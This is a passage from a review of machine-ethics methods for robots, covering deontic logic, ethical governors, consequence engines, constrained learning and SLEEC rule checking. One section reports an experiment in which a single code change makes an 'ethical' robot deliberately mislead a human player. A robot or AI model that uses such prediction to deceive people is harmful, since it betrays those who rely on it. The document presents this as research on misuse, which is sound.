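Waiting dominates both other actions because even its worst outcome is better than their best ones, so the robot ought to wait. To find out what the robot ought to do if it overtakes anyway, the software compares only the futures in which it overtakes. The best of these are the ones in which the robot announces itself, so if it overtakes, it ought to announce itself. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and it does not contradict the duty to wait. Shea-Blymyer treats a puzzle about holiday cottages in the same way. There ought to be no fence, but any fence ought to be white, so having no fence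 gets a value of 9, a white fence 8 and a fence of another colour 7.

Now suppose the robot is carrying urgent medicine, so waiting could go as badly as 3. Neither waiting nor overtaking with an announcement now dominates the other. Both are optimal, and the robot's only obligation is to do what both have in common, which is not to overtake silently. Dominance is a cautious standard, and in uncertain situations it leaves a robot with few obligations. It also fails when a breach is unavoidable. In a region where every cottage must have a fence, the logic again yields a contradiction, though people would still know to paint the fence white.

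### Checking a self-driving car's obligations

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied this logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for self-driving cars from Intel's Mobileye division. They translated four of its six rules:

- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut into a neighbouring lane recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- A car that wants to change lanes need not wait forever for a perfect gap.

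They left out rules about being careful where visibility is limited and avoiding accidents where possible, because these were too vague.

The rule on right of way shows how much a translator has to decide. The first version was that each car ought to see to it that it does not proceed unless all the others have given way. But a car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot help proceeding could meet that obligation only by making all the others give way. The revised rule is therefore that a car does not proceed if it has not been given right of way. The cars as a group also need an obligation to let some car go, since otherwise they could all wait forever.

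Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main finding is that Mobileye's proposal allows a car to facilitate accidents between other cars. Under the proposal, a car is responsible only for collisions that involve it. But a driver who brakes repeatedly can cause the car behind to brake hard and be hit by a third. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas express Mobileye's position as permission not to refrain from bringing about such an accident. In Horty's logic, not refraining from something one could avoid is equivalent to doing it, so this amounts to permission to bring the accident about.

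This is a good criticism of Mobileye's rules, but the formula covers fewer cases than the conclusion does. The operator applies only when the car's action guarantees the accident. Repeated braking usually just makes an accident more likely, so the proof doesn't cover most of the cases that worry people.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also wrote the first program that checks whether a controller has a given obligation. It works on a model of the controller with a finite number of states. Suppose the controller drives a car, and the value of a run is its shortest time to collision. For each action available now, the program works out the best and worst values that could follow, for example 4 to 7 seconds for braking, 3 to 6 for changing lanes and 1 to 3 for carrying on. It discards carrying on because the best value for that action, 3 seconds, is lower than the worst for braking, 4 seconds. It then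 uses an ordinary model checker, a program that searches every possible run, to test whether all runs that begin with braking or changing lanes avoid a rear-end collision. If they do, the car is obliged to avoid one.

They ran the program on a highway-driving controller that other researchers had designed. A positive result shows that the controller has the obligation, but doesn't show that the controller meets it. The result is still useful before anyone drives the car, because a controller that assigns too high a value to speed might not have the obligation.

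### Obligations for robots that learn

A robot that learns by trial and error chooses the actions that earn it the most reward, and writing good manners into a reward is difficult. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a home-care robot that earns more reward for finishing its tasks quickly. It must remind a woman to take her medicine, help her in and out of the shower, and make breakfast. But breakfast should usually follow the shower, the medicine should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and she may linger over her coffee. They suggest leaving the tasks in the reward and writing the manners as obligations that limit how the robot may earn it.

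*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) sets out a probabilistic version of Horty's logic and uses it to express an agent's obligations. This version compares actions by their average value instead of requiring one to be better in every case. An obligation can include a probability, as in "reach the goal without entering a hazard, with a probability of at least 85%".

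The algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the obligation. It goes through the robot's possible situations one at a time. In each, it excludes the actions that would make the probability of success too low and picks the most rewarding of the rest. It stops when no single change would increase the reward. Makarova and Abbas prove that the resulting policy satisfies the obligation, but not that it is the best such policy, because a better one may require several changes at once.

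The algorithm was tested on two small problems, one with four situations and one with six. It found the best policy on the smaller problem but got stuck on a worse one on the larger, where random experimentation helped only partly. With the obligation to avoid a hazard, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 attempts at its best setting. The tests covered only obligations to reach places and avoid hazards, so nobody has yet shown that the method works for everyday tasks such as preparing breakfast.

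The probability in the obligation is also an ethical choice. An 85% threshold allows the robot to enter the hazard, or never reach the goal, up to 15% of the time. Makarova and Abbas reply that engineers often derive such figures from the failure rates of components. That is reasonable for a hazard on the floor, but no failure rate can determine how often a robot may walk in on someone in the shower.

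*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) instead describes an agent that first infers from its reasons which moral obligation applies. If the obligation calls for a series of actions, a separate neural network trained only to fulfil that obligation chooses them. People can see which obligation the agent is acting on, but they cannot interpret the network that chooses the actions.

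### A test in place of a list of rules

All these methods need people to supply the rules or values. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) tries instead to supply a procedure, Kant's universal-rule test, which Marshall applied to engineers who automate jobs. Olson's logic evaluates an action together with its purpose, such as "I will make a false promise to repay Jan in order to get money to travel". The software assumes that everyone with that purpose, including the agent, acts in the same way, then checks for a contradiction. If it finds one, the action is impermissible.

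For the false promise, made by an agent called Karli, the proof goes like this:

1. Everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to repay it.
2. At least one other person wants money to travel, so people make false promises.
3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes them.
4. A promise produces money only if somebody believes it, so Karli's promise cannot get her the money.
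5. But Karli is making the promise in order to get the money, so she must think that it can. This contradicts step 4.

Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save her life passes the test, since the operation would still work if every surgeon did the same. A simple rule against causing harm would forbid the operation unless the rule included an exception.

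The logic contains no list of forbidden acts, but it relies on assumptions about the world, some of them doubtful. Step 3 is too strong, because people do make false promises and others still lend them money. Olson acknowledges this and plans to add terms such as "most" and "few". The description of the action also matters, as it did for Marshall. If Karli describes the murder as destroying a collection of cells, the murder may pass. Olson accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, though the procedure was meant to reduce the need for it.

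### When obligations conflict

Olson's test applies to one plan at a time, but a robot in service more often has to choose between two duties, such as obeying its user and helping someone it meets on the way. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) compares five ways of making this choice in a simulated search and rescue. The user tells the robot to rescue one particular victim out of five. Each victim has a deadline, and the robot can carry two people at a time. A rule forbids it to enter hazard zones. Each method was tested on the same 1,000 random maps, once with hazard zones that slowed the robot and once with zones that did not. The table shows the results for zones that did not slow the robot.

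| Design | Makes detours to save others | Obeys the hazard rule | Puts the assigned victim first | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | Has no other aim | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | Has no other aim | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful robot makes a detour only if it can still reach the assigned victim in time, and it makes at most one. It rescued 1.54 people per map on average, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic robot, which makes detours without that check. The utilitarian-deontic robot was freer to help others but rescued fewer people, likely because it calculates only whether picking up the next victim improves its score, not whom it will then be too late to save.

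When hazard zones slowed the robots, the deontic design rescued the assigned victim in 81.3% of cases, compared with 72.6% for the amoral design. Without the delay, the hazard rule prevented the rescue of almost a fifth of the assigned victims and protected nobody, because the zones posed no other danger in the simulation. A real hazard zone might injure the victim or destroy the robot, and the rule would then be useful. A robot programmed with the rule but not the reason for it cannot distinguish these cases.

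### Is the reasoning fast enough?

Reasoning in expressive logics is slow, and some of these logics have no general procedure for reaching an answer. Shea-Blymyer notes that this is true of logics about what two or more agents see to, even when those logics leave out time. The version of Horty's logic in the intensive care example is simple enough for a computer to decide every question. However, Shea-Blymyer cites an argument that this version is essentially standard deontic logic, with the same paradoxes.

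Checking a finite model of a controller is easier than proving theorems, but the computation required still grows quickly. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's program, it can double with each symbol an engineer adds to the obligation. Conditional obligations require even more computation, depending on how many steps ahead the condition reaches.

With a short list of simple rules, speed is not much of a problem. The defeasible rules for the robot arm took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner needed 12.5 seconds for each push. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a robot's whole stock of formulas to stay below about four million, which they thought theorem provers could already handle fast enough in 2006. That speed may be enough for deciding whether to phone someone's son, but not for the robot's fast control loop.

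### Whose code?

Bringsjord and colleagues express no preference among ethical theories. Their robots follow whatever code people select, and a hospital could mix theories, for example by weighing consequences when deciding painkiller doses and applying strict duties to mercy killing. They would keep robots out of life-or-death situations if the relevant ethicists and computer scientists cannot state the governing principles in plain language.

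A hospital still has to decide who selects the ethical code. Managers, nurses and patients might rate a delayed painkiller very differently, and a theorem prover works equally well with any of their ratings. The practical guidelines are more helpful here, because IEEE 7000 requires a team to ask the people affected and record how it ranked their values.

Programmers also decide part of the code of conduct, often without realising it. Waldner and colleagues found that a seemingly clear rule, "The cube must not be in the centre cell", could apply to the cube's midpoint or to the whole cube, and to the entire push or only to where the cube comes to rest. They scored the same 400 runs under each reading, and the arm's compliance ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. They recommend that every rule come with the exact reading its drafters intended, so that others can check the engineer's choice. A rule such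 as "respect the patient's privacy" would require its drafters to settle far more questions of meaning.

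## How does an ethical layer work inside a running robot?

Even when a rule's drafters agree on what it means, the robot's software has to apply it to each action before the robot moves. Most designs give this job to an ethical layer.

Vanderelst and Winfield give several reasons for keeping the layer separate from the rest of the software. Engineers can use the same layer in different robots, check it separately, and replace it when a robot moves to a place with different rules. The layer also holds all the data behind a decision, so it can produce a report if something goes wrong. However, someone can just as easily replace it with a worse one.

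### A veto before the motors

The simplest ethical layer can only block proposed actions. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech designed one for armed military robots and called it an *ethical governor*, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. It evaluates only proposed uses of lethal force.

The governor uses a list of prohibitions, mostly taken from the laws of war, and a list of obligations taken from the orders for a particular mission. Each entry has a logical condition, a plain-language explanation and a marker showing whether it is active. For example, one prohibition applies when the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark.

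When the controller proposes to use force, the governor turns the sensor data and the map into statements such as "the target is near a landmark". It then makes two checks:

1. If any active prohibition applies, it blocks the action.
2. If no prohibition applies, it looks for an active obligation that requires the action. If there is none, it blocks the action anyway.

When the governor blocks an action, the robot does nothing in its place and then returns to its mission. The operator and the planning software receive the reason for the block.

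An action therefore passes only if some rule requires it and none forbids it. This makes sense for lethal force, where wrongly holding back usually does less harm than wrongly attacking. If the test covered every movement, a hospital delivery robot would be unable to move, because no rule requires it to pass a trolley on the left. But a hospital could apply the test to a few actions, such as opening the medicine drawer.

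The two checks are easy to program, but it is hard to supply them with accurate information. The governor compares the certainty of each identification with a threshold that people set before the mission. Arkin's team assumed that robots would eventually be able to tell combatants from civilians accurately enough, but did not try to demonstrate it. If the map omits a landmark, the prohibition does not apply, and the logic cannot detect the mistake. Likewise, a rule to open the medicine drawer only for nurses can be no more reliable than the robot's ability to recognise a nurse.

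Arkin's team built their prototype in a simulator. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) also list a later paper by Arkin's group among the simulation-based studies.

### Weighing duties learned from cases

The governor never weighs one constraint against another, but a care robot has to do so all the time. *Robot Be Good*, a Scientific American article by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine. Its three duties are to make sure the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect her autonomy. Each duty is *prima facie*, meaning it holds unless another outweighs it. Reminding her too often or reporting her to the doctor too soon violates her autonomy.

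The Andersons gave a learning program cases in which people had already judged what was right, rather than ranking the duties themselves. The program searched for a general principle that fitted those judgements. The principle it found was that a robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote her welfare. The learning took place during design, and the Andersons then programmed the finished principle into a NAO, a small humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran.

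Before the robot starts, an overseer, typically a doctor, enters five facts about the medicine: when the patient should take it, the greatest harm that could come from missing it, how long that harm would take to develop, the greatest benefit it could bring, and how long before that benefit is lost. The robot uses these facts to calculate how far it is satisfying or violating each duty, and the results change as time passes.

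Suppose a woman refuses a vitamin tablet and a heart drug at noon. If the doctor has recorded that missing the vitamin does no harm and taking it brings a small benefit, the robot accepts her decision. The possible harm from missing the heart drug grows through the afternoon, until reminding her again becomes the better action under the robot's ethical principle. The robot emails the doctor only when the woman could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit.

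Bremner and colleagues credit the Andersons' system with showing that a principle learned from examples can still be transparent. The principle is one sentence long, so a doctor can read it and disagree with it. However, much of the ethical judgement goes into the five facts. If a cautious doctor overstates the harm of a missed dose, the robot will be more insistent, even though the principle has not changed. The Andersons also assume that the patient is a competent adult, and they would not let machines decide cases on which ethicists disagree. These limits probably rule out many decisions about patients with dementia.

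The Andersons present the NAO as a first demonstration, so it is not evidence that patients are better off with the robot. The robot could use the doctor's figures to work out that a missed dose was becoming dangerous, but it had no simulator, so it could not predict where the patient was about to walk.

### Simulating each action first

A consequence engine generates possible actions, simulates each one to predict its outcome, scores the outcomes and chooses an action. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains the scoring with an example in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

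| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe; the human falls |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe; the human falls |

If the human's score is the same for every action, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action with the lowest score for the human. In the table, that action is turning right and bumping into her, which keeps her out of the hole.

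Under this rule, the robot's own score matters only when the human's scores are equal. The robot would drive into the hole, taking a penalty of 10, to spare her a gentle bump. Asimov's laws imply the same. This priority may be acceptable for a cheap robot, but not for one carrying medicine that another patient urgently needs, unless the engine also scores the outcome for that patient.

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield argues that a consequentialist robot is practical because a simulation can estimate consequences, and that it is much harder to see how to build one that follows duties or virtues. Arkin's governor is a partial counterexample, since its checks on duties are simple. But it needs to classify situations correctly, and a consequence engine needs to predict what people will do, so both approaches require the robot to understand what is happening around it.

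A robot could also predict the outcomes of its actions without a simulator, by looking them up in a stored table. Vanderelst and Winfield note that this takes less computing power, but a simulation can give correct answers in situations the robot has not met before.

### The hole experiments

Winfield, Blum and Liu tested their engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, and the hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in the software. A camera system tracked each robot's position, and the simulator ran on a laptop because the robot's computer was not powerful enough.

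Every half-second, the engine could run about 300 seconds of simulation, enough to test about 30 actions for ten seconds each. Each action was a move to one of 30 points on a grid around the hole and the goal.

Because there were so many actions, the team used a program to score them instead of scoring them by hand as in the table. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) explain in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the program calculated a weighted sum of how close the action would bring the robot to its goal, whether it would put the robot or a human in danger, and how close it would bring the robot to the humans. Engineers have to choose the weights carefully so that progress towards the goal never outweighs a human's fall. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) makes a similar point about this kind of scoring and adds that validating such a robot takes expensive experiments.

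Dennis, Fisher and Winfield's own version filters the actions in steps instead of using the weights. It first keeps only the actions with the best outcome for the humans, then keeps only those among them with the best outcome for the robot. The robot then chooses the remaining action that brings it closest to its goal. They tested it in simulation, on a grid of 25 squares.

On its own, the e-puck avoided the hole in every run. The team then added a second e-puck as a stand-in for a human. It could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. In every run, the first robot left its route, intercepted the stand-in and then went on to its goal.

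When the first robot came close, the stand-in's own obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole, so the two did not collide. Winfield (2025) confirms that the score of 4 for a collision represented simple obstacle avoidance. The experiment therefore shows that the robot can get to the right place in time, but not that blocking someone's path is a safe way to stop her. A person looking at her phone would not steer around the robot and might trip over it.

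### Two people to save

In the last experiment, two stand-ins headed for the hole from the same distance. The team deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) reports the results of 33 runs:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Saved both | 3 |
| Saved one | 16 |
| Saved neither | 14 |

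In the 14 runs where the robot saved neither stand-in, it had enough time to save one. It failed because it started towards one, detected that the other was also in danger, and turned round, losing too much time to reach either.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, attribute this to a lack of memory. The engine starts afresh every half-second, so a tiny change in the stand-ins' positions can reverse its choice. They say that making the robot stick to its first decision would be "just as bad". That seems too harsh, because a robot that stuck with one person until she was safe or out of reach would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 runs, and could then have tried to save the other.

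Vanderelst and Winfield found a different failure when they moved the engine to two NAO robots, one of which stood in for the human. The human walks towards one of two tables, either of which may be dangerous. The other robot infers which table from the direction of the human's gaze. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that this version tests a selection of actions instead of a whole grid. The robot considers going to either table or to one of three points on the human's path.

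For each option, the software predicts how far from the danger the human will end up and converts that distance, *d* metres, into a score:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The human's score rises with the distance between the dangerous table and where she ends up, from 0.08 at the table to 0.5 at 25 centimetres, 0.92 at half a metre and almost 1 at a metre. She counts as in danger if her score is 0.75 or lower, which means she is within about 36 centimetres of the table. The software adds the robot's own score only if the human is out of danger and has given no order. If the scores of the best and worst options differ by more than 0.2, the layer sends the robot to the best one.

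Suppose the human is walking to the dangerous table. She scores 0.08 if the robot ignores her and almost 1 if it blocks her path a metre before the table. The difference is far above 0.2, so the layer cancels the robot's errand and sends it to intercept her.

This layer has no score for obedience. If a human who is standing still orders the robot to the dangerous table, the software leaves out the robot's own safety, so every option scores the same. The layer then does not interfere, and the robot obeys.

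The robot behaved as Asimov's laws require in all four of the planned experiments. Vanderelst and Winfield then added a second human and made both tables dangerous. They thought a reasonable robot would first save whoever was closest to danger and then try to save the other. Their robot instead saved the slower human, who was farther from danger. In ten more runs with both humans set to the same speed, small random differences made one slower, and the robot again chose that one.

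Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this. The layer adds the two humans' scores and looks for the single action with the best total, so it does not plan to rescue one human and then the other. Nobody had programmed the preference for slow walkers or the e-puck's dithering, and tests with one human revealed neither problem.

### Proposing an action nobody asked for

A veto cannot help a woman lying on her hallway floor, because no software has proposed an action to veto. The e-puck robot could rescue someone only because it tested every point on a small grid, and testing every point in a house would take far too long. Bremner and colleagues therefore added a planner that proposes three interception points only when they are needed. The first is the earliest point on the human's path that the robot can reach before the human does, and the other two are further along the path.

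Bremner and colleagues also replaced the single overall score with a BDI agent, a program that chooses actions by applying explicit rules to its beliefs (what it takes to be true), desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). In each cycle, the program updates its beliefs, finds the first rule whose condition holds and carries it out. Their agent had no goals of its own and needed only beliefs, such as "the human is close to danger", and rules for picking the best task.

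The rules compare tasks on one measure at a time, in the order of Asimov's laws: the human's distance from danger, the robot's distance from the place a human has commanded it to go, and the robot's own distance from danger. Waiting time or walking distance settles any remaining tie. Distances that are good enough count as equal, because otherwise an extra centimetre between the human and the danger would take priority over any command.

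Bremner and colleagues tested the system with two NAO robots, a dangerous object and a safe one. Their first four experiments reconstructed Vanderelst and Winfield's.

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Its own goal is the dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
| Obedience | The human orders it to the dangerous object | Went there |
| Save the human | The human walks towards the danger | Stopped her, then went to its own goal |
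| Save the human and obey | The same, but she has ordered it to the dangerous object | Stopped her, then obeyed |
| Extra rules | The human walks towards the danger, and waiting time counts | Stopped her closer to the danger, but directly on her path |

In the third experiment, the robot could go to either of two objects or to one of three points where it might intercept the human. Going to either object or to the last interception point would have let her get too close to danger. The other two points were both safe enough for her, so the agent chose the one that kept the robot farther from danger. The simulation had misjudged the walking times, and the robot arrived from the side, but it still stopped her because it revised its plan about once a second.

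In the fifth experiment, the agent chose a later interception point because the robot could get there early and wait. This made the interception more reliable but left less room for error if it failed. The team had also reduced the distance that counted as dangerous by half a metre so that the extra rules would work in such a small arena.

The results come from single demonstration runs, which the team describes as representative of several, so they do not give a success rate. The conditions were also favourable, because the robot walked about twice as fast as the human and overhead cameras tracked them both. A care robot may be faster than a woman with a walking frame but will not be faster than most children.

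The rules have an important advantage over a weighted sum because the log records the agent's beliefs and each comparison. An investigator can see, for example, that the robot disobeyed an order because obeying would have left the human in danger. But the planner can only propose that the robot stand in someone's way. It cannot help someone who has already fallen unless a programmer has added a call for help to its options. Bremner and colleagues accept that the planner will not generalise well and suggest using machine learning to search for better plans.

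### How to make an ethical robot harmful

The ability to predict what will harm someone can also be used to harm them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) reports three experiments in which two NAO robots played a version of the shell game, where a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for the human player and walked to one of two buttons. The other acted as the player's assistant and knew which button was correct. It could do nothing, go to either button or point to either one, and it predicted the outcome of each option.

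They changed a single line of code between the experiments, the one that decides how good an outcome is:

| Version | Value of an outcome | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Points to the right button if she is heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | The robot's own score | Goes to the right button itself |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button if she is heading for the right one |

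The aggressive version did nothing when the player was already making a mistake. It never went to the correct button itself, so it gained nothing from her loss.

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers cannot prevent the misuse of ethical robots. They consider requiring each robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable the robot if the check failed, but doubt that this would deter a determined designer or hacker. They call for regulation backed by law, and warn that without it, ethical robots will increase the risk of misuse.

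The aggressive version supports this conclusion better than the competitive one. The competitive robot ignores the player's choice, so any robot that knows the right button could do the same without an ethical layer. The aggressive robot has to predict where the player is going and how she will respond in order to mislead her. The experiment makes this easy because the player always believes the robot when it points. A real player would presumably stop trusting it after losing a few times, although a single bad suggestion about medicine could harm a patient.

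The claim that ethical robots increase the overall risk is harder to support. Robots without an ethical layer also predict people's movements, for example to avoid bumping into them, and a hostile programmer could misuse those predictions too. Showing that ethical layers increase the overall risk would require comparing the harm they prevent with the extra harm they make possible, which these experiments do not attempt.

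Bringsjord's team proposes building the ethical reasoning into the robot's operating system, so that it can refuse to install a conflicting module or overrule it. This would make tampering harder, although the team did not offer the design as a reply to Vanderelst and Winfield. In the team's example, as described by Bremner and colleagues, a NAO robot guards a prisoner of war. When the prisoner attacks, a self-defence module favours hitting back, but the robot's duties towards detainees forbid it. Under this design, a technician could not make the robot aggressive by editing one module, but a dishonest manufacturer could still make it aggressive because the manufacturer writes the operating system. The argument for regulation therefore still applies.

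### A governor that reads instructions

More recent designs replace some of the hand-written rules with machine learning. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, propose a veto for robot arms. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines a neural network with explicit rules. The network is DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained further on written descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. It reads a description of the arm's task and estimates the probability that the task is unsafe. A formula turns this into a risk score:

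risk = 0.6 × (probability that the task is unsafe) + 0.2 × (uncertainty) + 0.2 × (variance)

Uncertainty is 1 minus the larger of the two probabilities, safe and unsafe. Variance measures how far apart these probabilities are. If the risk reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position instead of doing the task.

A task with a 10% probability of being unsafe gets a risk score of about 0.11, one with 50% gets 0.40, and one with 90% gets 0.59. The last two terms partly cancel because variance is highest when the network is most certain. The score therefore depends mainly on the first term, and the formula does little more than apply a cut-off to the network's estimate.

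That estimate is often wrong. On 2,782 test descriptions, the network was right about 73% of the time. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable actions and missed 419 unacceptable ones, almost a third of those it should have caught. A conservative safety filter, which is what the designers call the governor, would make more false alarms than misses. During training, the network's error fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on examples it had already seen but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on new ones, a clear sign that it was memorising examples.

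The robot-arm tests used simulated task descriptions, and the designers leave trials on real robots for later. They intend the governor to assess the purpose of a task and leave physical hazards to other safety systems. Unlike Arkin's governor, it does not check the robot's surroundings, so "carry the knife to the table" gets the same score whether the kitchen is empty or a toddler is standing by the table, unless the description mentions the toddler.

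### Learning reasons and learning to act on them

Reinforcement learning can build ethics into a robot's behaviour during training. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes AJAR, a framework in which several judging programs, one for each moral value, weigh arguments for and against the learner's actions and set its reward. The moral reasons are then only implicit in the behaviour it learns.

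*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz, describes an agent that keeps its reasons in a form people can read. The agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. It could push someone off the bridge on the way, and people sometimes fall into the river and need rescuing. A "moral judge", which was also a program in the tests, corrects the agent when it ignores its duty not to push people or its duty to rescue them, and adds the missing reason to its rules. The judge also teaches the agent which duty takes priority.

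Besides its neural networks for delivery and rescue, the agent has a third that estimates the risk that a step will push someone off the bridge. The software blocks any step with an estimate above 0.8. Like Arkin's governor, this veto can only block actions, so the helpful actions come from the rescue network.

Dargasz taught the agent to put rescue first and ran 1,000 tests. It delivered the package every time. Someone fell into the water in 631 tests, and the agent rescued someone in all of them. It pushed someone off the bridge in all 44 tests where its two duties conflicted and in no others.

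A second agent learned from a single reward that combined the delivery task with both duties. It rescued people in all 874 tests in which someone needed rescuing, and pushed nobody. It had learned that it could wait a moment for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the water in time. It had also learned where people would fall in, and waited there.

The second agent clearly did better in this world. Dargasz defends the first by arguing that the judge did not know how long a person could stay afloat, so putting rescue first was reasonable, and that this priority still makes sense in a new place where the old timings are wrong. This defence has some merit, but the priority causes problems when the odds change. In one set of tests, every run began with the two duties in conflict, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person off the bridge. When someone in the water had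 a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent completed 761 rescues in 1,000 runs and pushed someone off the bridge in 456. When Dargasz raised the chance of drowning to 30%, it completed only 413 rescues and pushed someone off in 450. The agent followed the same priority in both cases because its rules do not account for probabilities. A consequence engine with accurate estimates could have compared the two risks.

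The agent's skills also depended on the layout. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, the agent kept going to the old place and rescued someone in only 99 of the 396 runs that required a rescue. Retraining the rescue network fixed this without changes to the other networks or the moral rules. But when she took a person who was blocking one of two bridges and put them on the other, she had to retrain both the network that guards against pushing and the one that delivers the package.

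Readable reasons do not guarantee that the agent acts on them in the way people expect. In one test, it pushed someone into the river on its way to rescue somebody else, then rescued the person it had pushed. Its stated reason, that it ought to rescue people in the water, was correct throughout, but the judge expected it to help whoever had fallen in first. The network had learned to start with the nearest person because it was rewarded for emptying the river as quickly as possible.

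## How can a robot's ethical rules be collected and checked before use?

The moral judge in Dargasz's simulation corrected its agent only after the agent had done something wrong. On a hospital ward, a patient could be harmed before each correction, so developers need to find bad rules before the robot starts work, which they can do only if the rules are exact enough to check. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) treats precise, consistent and complete requirements as a precondition for verification, and warns that conduct people find obviously reasonable is very hard to write down as a requirement.

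### From a principle to a rule

One way to write such requirements is as SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules, which Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each rule specifies a response to an event, followed by any exceptions.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how a team turns principles into rules. The team first lists what the robot can sense and do. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and users then work out which principles those abilities affect. For example, a camera that can detect a fall can also film someone getting dressed, so it affects privacy. Next, the group looks for a *proxy*, something the robot can detect or do that stands in for a principle. A robot with speech recognition can ask for assent as a proxy for respecting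 autonomy. Finally, the group writes rules for using each ability.

One widely used example concerns a care robot and a pair of curtains. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, give it with two exceptions, which in slightly different words are:

- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
- unless she is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and tells her why,
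- unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

The robot follows the last exception that applies. It keeps the curtains closed if she is undressed and calm, but opens them if she is undressed and highly distressed, so her distress takes priority over her privacy.

To apply this rule, which is meant to protect her privacy, the robot has to look at her to find out whether she is undressed. Calinescu and colleagues expect teams to discover problems like this and go back to change the robot's abilities. If no combination of abilities and rules works, they would cancel the robot, which they consider a good outcome.

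People write SLEEC rules in a restricted language that resembles English but has an exact meaning for software. Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for ALMI, a prototype home robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and calls for help in an emergency:

| Event | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If she is busy, remind her later |
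| Smoke alarm | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| Person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If she does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

### Finding rules that clash

These rules can conflict, even though each looks sensible. Suppose the woman falls and refuses a call, and the smoke alarm goes off a minute later. The robot cannot obey both rules, because the smoke rule requires a call within the next two minutes and the fall rule forbids one for the next three.

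Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, so that it always ends before the smoke rule's deadline and the robot can obey both rules. But this weakens her refusal, because after one minute no rule stops the robot from calling. An exception for fire would have been better, and in their description of the finished robot the smoke alarm does override the ban.

The fall rule's problem is worse, because it forbids the robot to call for help without the woman's assent even when she is unconscious and needs help most. The revised rule applies the ban only if she is responsive. The robot must now also be able to check this, for example by asking whether she is all right and detecting a reply.

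Two tools search for such problems. SLEEC-TK compares rules in pairs, using a mathematical notation for events in time, and a companion tool from 2025 uses a language model to help people understand and repair what it finds. LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set of rules together. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, explain its method with simplified curtain rules like these:

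| Rule | When | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user asks for open curtains and is not underdressed | Open them within 30 minutes |
| B | The user asks for open curtains and is not underdressed | Send the "open" signal at once |
| C | The robot sends the "open" signal | Open them within 20 minutes |
| D | The user asks for open curtains | Do not open them for 40 minutes |

To test rules A and D for a conflict, the tool translates them into logic. It then uses a solver to search for a sequence of events in which the user triggers rule A and the robot obeys both rules. No such sequence exists, because the curtains would have to open within 30 minutes and also stay closed for 40.

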